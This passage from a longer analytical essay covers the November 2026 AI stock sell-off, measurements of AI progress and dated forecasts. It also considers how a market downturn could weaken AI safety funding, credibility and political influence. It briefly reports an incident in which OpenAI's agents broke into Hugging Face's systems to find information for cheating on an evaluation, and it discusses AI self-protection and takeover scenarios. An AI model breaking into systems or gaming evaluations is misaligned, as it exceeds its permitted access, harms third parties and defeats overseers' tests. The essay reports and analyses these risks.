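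Researchers can sometimes test one step that a warning depends on, as the Falmouth meeting did for recombinant DNA. The argument about AI, as Swoboda and colleagues describe it, also has separate steps: people will struggle to specify what they want, a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, and its abilities may grow very quickly once it can improve itself. Researchers can look for the first two in existing systems. They can study the third by measuring whether each improvement makes the next one harder, which was the gap in Good's reasoning. Finding that a system accepts being switched off would be evidence against the claim about self-protection, though weak evidence if the system is much less capable than those the warning describes.

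A calculation can also count against a conditional claim. Freitas's estimate of waste heat ruled out the fastest version of grey goo for the designs then on paper, regardless of when anyone might build a replicator. The capability might also arrive without the dangerous feature, as in Drexler's fixed factory.

People who warn of catastrophe often say that weaker systems are harmless and that the danger begins above some threshold. That may be true, but then people learn little from each safe system below the threshold, and the claim is very hard to test unless the warner says roughly where the threshold lies. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict requirements for AI models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations, which it thought might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower figure for anyone to download.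 The safe release did not falsify the proposal, which was a precaution and not a prediction, but it did give a reason to raise the lower figure. People could see that reason only because The Future Society had stated a number.

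## The AI sell-off of November 2026 and the record of AI progress

When nanotechnology hype deflated, nobody could measure how far Drexler's factory was from working, because nobody was building one. AI in late 2026 is easier to judge because share prices are public every day and several organisations regularly test what the leading models can do. In November, share prices fell while the models' test results improved.

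### From the October peak to December

American share indexes reached record highs on 6 October 2026. The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and two days later the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, its biggest one-day drop since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. The Nasdaq Composite, which depends more on technology companies, fell 5.5%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 9.3% that day and its rival AMD lost 17.3%.

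Prices recovered a little, then fell again around the share offering of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its shares, sold at $83 each in the largest public offering ever, started trading on 19 November and briefly reached $115.10. The S&P 500 fell 2% that day, and more than 90% of its companies lost value, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported that Anthropic closed at $88.30, down 9.1% but still above its offering price.

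Reporters ranked that week differently. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) called it the worst since early April 2025 for all three main American indexes, while Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, called the Nasdaq's fall the steepest since 2020. Measured from the previous Friday's close, given in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), the S&P 500 lost 8.6% that week and the Nasdaq Composite lost 10.0%. The Composite had also lost about 10% in the tariff week of April 2025, so which of the two weeks was worse depends on hundredths of a percentage point. Croucher's description better fits the narrower Nasdaq 100, which had its worst week since March 2020, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

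The next week was Wall Street's strongest in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Even so, both indexes were on course for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). AI shares fell again on 4 December, and the S&P 500 ended that week almost unchanged.

| Close | S&P 500 | Below October record | Nasdaq Composite | Below October record |
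|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 7,354 | about 6% | 24,315 | about 12% |
| 13 November | 7,562 | about 3% | 25,136 | about 9% |
| 19 November | 7,176 | about 8% | 23,879 | about 13% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | about 12% | 22,618 | about 18% |
| 27 November | 7,298 | about 7% | 24,130 | about 13% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | about 7% | 24,187 | about 12% |

On 4 December the S&P 500 was still up about 6.6% for the year and the Nasdaq about 4.1%. Companies that depend on AI spending had much heavier losses. Nvidia had fallen more than 40% from its October peak by 20 November. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, had lost at least half their value by 5 November. Companies outside technology did much better. On 4 December more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

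### Why investors sold

Most of the analysts' explanations for the sell-off concern money and politics. The largest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to forecasts the European Central Bank cited in November. Croucher reports that most of the big cloud companies now spend more on AI than their businesses generate in cash, so they borrow the difference, partly off their balance sheets. Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, about half of it within five years, according to Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

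Borrowing was also becoming more expensive. The yield on ten-year American government bonds was around 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again in December. Smaller companies that build data centres had found it harder to raise money since rates rose in late summer. On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

The midterm elections added a political risk, because candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won federal and state races. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies expected to add in the United States in 2028. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that estimate and quoted the fund manager Ted Parkhill, who said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of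 AI". He also had no doubt that AI would transform the world.

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November during a personal scandal, and the company's shares lost 23% in the week of Anthropic's offering. That same week Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November and the shares jumped, but they dropped 7.8% on 4 December after a report that Nvidia would miss a regulatory filing deadline.

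OpenAI's revenue was the news that bore most directly on the technology itself. The company ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Flat sales might mean that new models are no longer worth more to customers than earlier ones. They might also mean that customers preferred a competitor's model, which would be bad for OpenAI's investors but little evidence about AI as a whole.

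### What the models did in the same weeks

On 5 November, the day of the 4.4% drop, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

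This is a mild form of the process Good described, though a doubled pace may not double again. The estimate also covers only tasks with a clear goal, which are easier to practise and score than most jobs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The company gave a more cautious account in its amended share-offering document on 10 November. It said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

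Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress at that rate. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. OpenAI's revenue stalled while its newest model was about level with the best on this measure.

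An index of test scores doesn't measure whether customers will pay for the improvement, which matters more to investors than the scores. But the autumn's evidence fits a downturn in investment without a slowdown in capabilities, as in the British railway mania.

The evidence covers only a few weeks, and a shortage of money takes time to affect research. Companies trained the models of November 2026 on chips and in buildings they had paid for well before the sell-off. If lenders withdraw or local governments block construction, progress could slow in 2027 or 2028, as the UBS estimate suggests. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, told clients in November that there was no compelling evidence yet that the spending boom had peaked.

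### Forecasters who expected too little

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

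Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, also underestimated progress. He predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

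Todd's comparison helps explain how shares could fall during rapid progress. OpenAI's revenue was part of a total that exceeded the superforecasters' prediction, but it fell short of OpenAI's own target, which mattered more to investors.

Most AI forecasters since 2025 have given dates that were too late, whereas nanotechnology's promoters and critics both gave dates that were much too early. However, Todd scored predictions about revenue and test results, and success at those does not show that predictions of harm are right.

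Warnings about AI that came with dates have held up less well than forecasts of its abilities. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, although an economist quoted by Xinhua attributed the latest fall more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs. The period Amodei gave runs until 2030, so his warning has not failed, but the evidence from the first year and a half is against it.

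### *AI 2027*

The best-known warning with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027. Superintelligence follows within the year, and in one of the two endings AI wipes out humanity by about 2030.

*AI 2027* was named for the year its writers thought most likely, which is different from a median, the date they thought the event equally likely to fall before or after. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. In November 2025 he said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date around 2030. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at about 2034.

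The group also graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Then coding models improved quickly, and in the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. The dates have moved in both directions and the group published its reasons, so readers can check whether each change followed the evidence, though frequent revisions make it easy for critics to say that the forecasters are guessing.

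The scenario's most specific claim about markets was wrong. It predicted that by late 2026 the stock market would be up 30% for the year, led by its fictional company and Nvidia, but the S&P 500 had risen less than a quarter as much by 4 December. The scenario did better on research. It predicted that AI would speed up the company's algorithmic progress by half in early 2026, and METR's assessment suggests a substantial speed-up by October, though METR measured how fast the models improved, which also depends on computing power. The dates that matter most to the scenario's warning start in March 2027.

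### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and June 2026

Investors and politicians had drawn conclusions about AI from bad news several times before. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on reasoning problems. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost under $6 million. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, wiping out almost $600 billion in market value, because investors thought AI companies might need far fewer chips.

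R1 was evidence that AI capability was spreading faster than expected, so it was a strange reason to stop worrying. People mostly used it to argue that the United States had no time for caution. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Two weeks after Nvidia's fall, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". But Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who had just led an international report on AI safety, said that a closer race was usually bad for safety.

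Companies responded to cheaper AI by building more of it. The four largest American spenders planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025, and in July of that year Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, was closer to the usual pattern of deflation. OpenAI had set very high expectations, and many users found the model only a little better than the ones it replaced. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote two days later that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". Later that month, AI shares fell for a few days, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that investors were overexcited.

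Krishnan's verdict came too early. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model of that spring, so it disappointed only relative to its publicity. By the end of November 2025, an Anthropic model had reached nearly five hours.

Sacks had a better argument than his slogan suggests. He disputed the prediction that the leading model would improve itself and leave all its competitors behind, noting that the best models were close in performance. They still were in November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch's index. His argument has held up less well on self-improvement, since METR now attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. A close race also does not make a dangerous capability safer, so it is evidence only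 against warnings that depend on one company pulling far ahead.

The market fell again on 5 June 2026. The S&P 500 lost 2.64% and the Nasdaq 4.18% after strong employment figures and a rush to sell AI shares, according to The News International's *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks* (2026). Four months later both indexes were at record highs.

### How far a sell-off should change an estimate

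A fall in AI shares is some evidence that progress has stalled, because investors would sell if it had. But they also sell for other reasons. Suppose somebody is 80% confident that AI progress is on track, and thinks that a sell-off like November's has a 30% chance of happening in a given period if it is and a 50% chance if it has stalled. After the sell-off, their confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 71%.

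The drop is modest because sell-offs are fairly common either way. Someone who thinks that interest rates and elections explain nearly everything might put the chances of a sell-off at 40% and 45%, and would then drop only from 80% to 78%. In the analysis that separates a technology's arrival from its danger, this change affects only the probability of arrival.

The same arithmetic can mislead if people apply it to every scare and ignore other evidence. Suppose DeepSeek, GPT-5, June 2026 and November 2026 are treated as four independent sell-offs, each 30% likely if progress was continuing and 50% likely if it was not. Confidence in progress would then fall from 80% to about 34%, yet the models improved faster over that period than most forecasters had expected. The four events were not independent, because each involved the same highly priced companies and the same doubts about their spending.

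Direct measurements of progress should count for more than share prices. Suppose a new record on Epoch's index during the same weeks had an 80% chance if progress was on track and a 20% chance if progress had stalled, since companies can still make small gains during a stall. A new record would then raise the 71% to about 91%, higher than before the sell-off. The numbers are invented, but test results should still count for more as long as they depend more closely on progress than share prices do.

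If the top score on Epoch's index rises by only a few points in 2027, after years of rising by about 14 points a year, that would be much better evidence of a capability slowdown than the fall in share prices in November.

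## How a downturn could change the standing of AI safety arguments

A fall in AI shares is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it could change how many people work on the danger and how many listen to them. It could do so by affecting funding for AI safety work and advocates' credibility, access to politicians and alliances with other groups. The first large fall in prices came only on 5 November 2026, so there is more evidence of how vulnerable each of these is than of damage already done. Advocates also had more standing to lose than usual, because they had received exceptional public attention in September.

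### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

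Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

A quiet decade would hardly count against Hubinger's figure. Suppose a listener thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Waiting cannot confirm the figure either, so its standing depends mostly on Hubinger's reputation and the field's.

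On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. CNN's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026) quotes his warning that AI's growing ability to improve itself "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. He also wanted the American government to let companies agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law, and wanted democracies to seek an arrangement with authoritarian governments.

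Amodei also made a much riskier forecast. He wrote that, without a slowdown, AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. That period ends in September 2027. He said "could" and attached a condition, but critics who count missed dates are unlikely to remember either qualification.

Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the proposal on outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). *Time* ran a cover story on the alarm, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a week after Coxon resigned.

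Warnings of catastrophic AI risk had already lost standing once during the AI boom. Advocates influenced Congress and the European Union in 2023, but Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* argues that their extreme claims then turned people against them. Techdirt is hostile to the movement, but Amodei gave a similar account in a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). He wrote that warnings of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language, and that attention had then swung to AI's opportunities, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger". AI shares rose for most of that time, which does not fit Brown's account of promises and warnings inflating and deflating together. A warning's standing can evidently fall during a boom, so a market recovery would not necessarily restore it.

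### Money

Some AI safety funding already depends on wealthy technology investors, and advocates hope for much more from fortunes made in AI itself. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the nonprofit Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

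Part of this dependence became measurable when Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of gifts. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic, employees have pledged some of their shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch estimated the total at $156 billion when the share price was about $95. The total is entirely in shares, so the other rows of the table follow from the share price.

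| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges | Company's matching shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 (early on the first day) | $80 billion | $23 billion | $53 billion | $156 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74 billion | $21 billion | $49 billion | $144 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $70 billion | $20 billion | $46 billion | $136 billion |
| $41.50 (half the offering price) | $35 billion | $10 billion | $23 billion | $68 billion |

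Each one-dollar fall in the share price removes about $1.6 billion. Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline that TechCrunch reported to be the offering price. The first such gift would require a share price of about $124.50, so a weak market would also prevent the fund from growing.

Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. The November sell-off therefore reduced the amount charities hope to receive, but the actual amount will depend on the share price in 2027.

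It is unknown how much of any charitable money from Anthropic's IPO will reach AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes nonprofits trying to direct some of it towards causes from global health to animal welfare. Anthropic's recent gifts include money for a food bank and a shelter in the San Francisco area. The payment most closely connected to warnings about AI is the $40 million it gave this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

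Some donors defend owning AI shares as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, their wealth grows along with the danger, and if it stalls, they lose money when it is less urgently needed. The hedge fails when shares fall while the models keep improving, as happened in November. Owning the shares also gives donors a financial reason to oppose the strictest measures, such as a pause in development.

A crash in another industry has already hurt AI safety. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for a fund whose priorities included AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. AI safety research continued partly because another funder, Open Philanthropy, got its money mainly from an early stake in Facebook. Organisations with several unrelated donors should survive an AI crash better than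 those that rely on donations from Anthropic's employees.

### Credibility

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Bubble Politics* that the policy debate is more exposed to a burst bubble than any market. The experts whom politicians trust earned that trust by saying that AI would advance faster than most people expected, repeatedly citing the most impressive test results and investment figures. Officials keep notes of these conversations and may reread them after a crash.

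Leicht thought a crash could happen without a slowdown, because many AI investments depend on incompatible futures. For example, investors were backing both vast data centres in a few countries to serve the whole world and national data centres in many countries that would make those unnecessary. Some of these bets must fail even if AI succeeds. But he doubted that politicians would distinguish a failed investment from a failed technology.

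The journalist Kelsey Piper had made a similar prediction in a Vox newsletter in August 2024. Piper argued that the case for AI safety does not depend on hype, so a disappointing model would not weaken it. There is no reason to think that systems able to reason as well as people, and much faster, are impossible. Companies will keep trying to build them because they would be commercially valuable, and nobody knows how to supervise them. But many people take "AI safety" to mean the claim that superintelligence is only a few years away, so after a bust Piper expected to hear that "it turns out we didn't need AI safety".

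Piper's distinction is sound, but it leaves out urgency. A government deciding how much to spend on safety this year has to consider when the systems will arrive, and the case for urgency weakens if progress slows. Piper (2025) later wrote in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* that AI was neither going away nor slowing down.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, rejects predictions that human-level AI is close but still accepts much of the warning about its risks. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames the people who made those predictions for making AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be. He still wants much more work on safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be a long time.

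The best-known people warning of catastrophic AI risk did not change their minds when expectations fell in 2025. That December, after the disappointing release of GPT-5, the journalist Garrison Lovely published interviews in MIT Technology Review with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and Daniel Kokotajlo, among others. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Lovely's account of the project in Obsolete, introduces them as still worried. People who make a conditional claim should stand by it after a missed date, but people who had staked their reputations on the claim would do the same, so their persistence is little evidence that it is true.

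### Who is giving the warning

Since September, prominent critics have attacked who is giving the warnings more than the predicted dates. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such alarm. Coxon's claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ball complained that journalists assumed the people building the technology must know best. He notes that when Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter had no question for him. Ball thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of inventors so brilliant that their creations are bound to be dangerous.

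Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks the warnings are sincere but untrustworthy. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he writes that practically all AI safety advocates belong to the Rationalists, a community that formed around online forums devoted to clear thinking, and have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues and adds that their warnings give AI companies free publicity.

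Karpf's objection, like Garfinkel's examination of Yudkowsky's record, is about how much to trust the people giving the warnings. If a thousand people reached a belief by talking to one another, their signatures count for much less than a thousand independent judgements. But outsiders can check some of the evidence themselves, including how the models behave in tests. Hinton and Bengio also made their names in neural networks long before they gave these warnings, so the picture of people persuading one another fits them poorly.

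The suspicion that warnings are marketing is harder to dismiss when a company's shares rise on them. *AI: The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) recounts one such episode, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticised in *The New York Times* on 5 December. On 30 November a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of online banking. While it was circulating, Amodei called for more regulation of advanced AI, OpenAI agreed, and Anthropic's shares jumped. Anthropic published the research that evening, and it had not broken RSA.

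One morning's jump is weak evidence, because AI shares had been swinging violently for weeks. Warnings can also worry investors. Two days after Amodei's September essay, AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported that investors were weighing what a slowdown might cost them. The alarm about encryption also had some basis. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

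A downturn would probably make it easier to say that AI safety advocates exaggerated AI's progress, but harder to say that their warnings are good for business.

### Political access

According to Leicht, policies against catastrophic risk have no natural supporters on either the right or the left. Many politicians on the right accept that AI is advancing quickly but dislike regulation, while many on the left favour regulation but distrust predictions of rapid progress because they associate them with Silicon Valley. He thought a crash would give both groups a reason to ignore the subject, and feared that populists would then replace careful policy with a general attack on the industry.

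The populist turn came before the sell-off and helped cause it, because the election of candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction worried investors. Opponents of data centres have gained influence as the market has fallen, but this doesn't mean politicians are more interested in superintelligence.

Falling prices also give opponents of regulation a new argument. The investor Clem Chambers said on 5 November that restrictions on AI could cut American share prices by 30% to 40%, according to EconoTimes' *Chambers Says AI Curbs Could Put U.S. Stocks at Risk* (2026). He expected a 25% fall unless Democrats made clear they did not oppose AI. On 4 December the S&P 500 was less than 1% below its level on the day he spoke, but politicians may find the argument persuasive if prices drop further. AFP's *An AI reckoning?* (2026) describes AI as one of the main drivers of American economic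 growth and says companies are borrowing heavily to pay for it. A government that fears a recession has a reason to avoid imposing new costs on them.

Karpf doubts that access is worth much now. He thinks President Trump's government lacks both the will and the competent staff to regulate AI well, so he puts his hopes in local fights over data centres.

AI companies are still asking for rules. The Next Web reported that on the day Amodei called for regulation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Leaders of rich companies can usually get a hearing in a downturn, but independent advocates may not, especially those who rely on the companies for introductions or campaign money.

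### Allies

AI safety advocates counted Anthropic among their closest allies for most of its existence, but some broke with it publicly in the months before it sold shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares started trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Coxon spoke to them. Anthropic replied that it was still trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too.

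This is the clearest change in any of the four channels since November, but the fall in share prices did not cause it. While the market was still rising, the critics had already begun objecting to how fast Anthropic was building more powerful AI. Advocates will probably lose some money and influence because of the split, but it makes the charge that they are advertising for the company harder to believe.

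Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner who wants to restrict AI companies, argues in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and some Christian groups are already angry about AI. These groups are possible allies, but according to Ellen many of them distrust AI safety researchers for working with the companies while neglecting people AI had already harmed. Karpf writes that such groups can use the insiders' warnings as another argument against data centres but should not rely on the insiders themselves.

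### Keeping quiet or pressing for restrictions

Leicht advises advocates to do nothing if a crash comes. He thinks it is too late to hedge their earlier statements, because sceptics would quote every qualification as proof that the field is collapsing. He also warns against telling politicians that the bubble may have burst but some technical trend has continued. Even if true, he expects this to sound pedantic and remind listeners of what the speaker used to say. He says advocates should "go into hiding a little bit" and return when people start discussing the subject again.

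The history of nanotechnology offers some support for Leicht's advice. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology kept repeating its warning after regulators had lost interest, but few people listened. Silence also has drawbacks that Leicht does not consider. After the AI slumps of the 1970s and 1980s, experts who avoided discussing human-level machines left the argument to people outside the field. Berg and Singer kept their standing by explaining in public what they had got wrong, and research on false alarms also somewhat supports openness. Leicht's advice would be most harmful in a downturn like that of November 2026, when the models are still improving and officials most need to be told so.

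Ellen argues the opposite, that a crash is the best moment to restrict AI companies. He expects executives to be short of money, journalists to turn on firms they had praised, and the public to be angry about the waste. He gives four reasons why advising from inside institutions would no longer work. First, this approach was already failing, since OpenAI had closed its team for controlling superintelligence. Second, people would ridicule talk of powerful AI. Third, lasting reform needs agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other, and AI safety is too insular to bring them together. Fourth, reform may also require confrontational methods such as civil disobedience, and the field has no training in them. He proposes funding a separate movement instead.

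He preferred this to waiting for a frightening accident, because the industry might keep its political and financial support even after one. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 partly supports his view, since American share indexes were at record highs less than three months later.

People who replied to Ellen doubted that a crash would weaken AI companies much, because the companies could quickly cut spending on training and keep selling their existing models. They also expected computing power to become cheap because cloud companies would have too much of it. Ellen accepted this and also worried that researchers freed from commercial pressure might use the cheap computing power to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Transformer also expected rich and determined companies to buy computing power for a fraction of its cost. In *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*,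 the economist Grace Blakeley (2026) argues that a bust would concentrate power in the largest firms unless their opponents organise.

Crashes sometimes lead to regulation. The historian Margaret O'Mara reminded Transformer of the rules that President Franklin Roosevelt introduced after the Great Depression. But those rules mostly governed banks and the sale of shares, the activities that had just cost people their savings. Congress likewise passed a law on company accounts after the accounting scandals that followed the dotcom crash. After an AI crash, new laws would probably deal first with debt and disclosure, and Ellen's movement would have to persuade people that lawmakers should address the risk of extinction too.

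Since 2024, some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long funded AI safety, have recommended preparing for a possible crash. They advise safety organisations to plan for lower donations. They also advise advocates to say publicly that AI shares might crash, and to avoid tying their case to how impressive the next model will be. This advice takes little effort to follow and is useful whether or not a crash comes, but it doesn't help advocates who have already tied their reputations to fast progress.

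### Comparing AI with the older cases

Leading nanotechnologists disowned grey goo because they thought the self-replicating machines it described were impossible and feared that public alarm would threaten their funding. In AI, the heads of the leading companies give the warning themselves. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares in the United States have a legal reason to list every serious risk, so the statement is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than Hubinger's remark. Having published it, they would still find it awkward to call the warning science fiction later.

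Academic critics such as El Louadi, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), dispute the claims of near-certain extinction in *AI 2027* and in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But no critic has had the position that Smalley had, as the most famous scientist in a field whose funders agreed with him. AI companies would be more likely to stop mentioning the danger than to deny it, and they would have a motive to stop if lenders or customers began to hold it against them. There was no sign of this by early December.

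The argument over AI may be shifting in part to nearer harms, as the argument over nanotechnology shifted to nanoparticles. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, titled his article *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). Researchers argue in an essay from Harvard's Ash Center that AI's carbon emissions, its pressure on workers and its damage to public information will outlast the hype.

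Concern about nanoparticles easily displaced concern about grey goo because companies were selling nanoparticles and nobody was building self-copying machines. AI companies are openly trying to build the systems that the catastrophic warnings describe. While they continue to make progress, people can worry about both a crash and superintelligence. A deep recession would make this harder, because it would leave politicians little time for anything else.

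Experiments changed the debate over recombinant DNA within four years of Asilomar, but the evidence about AI has so far pointed towards danger. OpenAI said its system broke into Hugging Face while going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", looking for secret information it could use to cheat on an evaluation. ABC News reports that some researchers reject the word "rogue" because the system was pursuing a goal that people had set. Wiener feared something similar in 1960, a machine that does what its operators asked in a way they never wanted. The incident supports the claim that people struggle to specify their goals, but it is weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to escape human control.

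Researchers cannot yet run an equivalent of the Falmouth meeting or the mouse experiment. The worst case in AI is a system more capable than any that exists, and researchers would have to build it before they could test it. Tests can rule out particular dangers in today's models, but the results go out of date with each new release.

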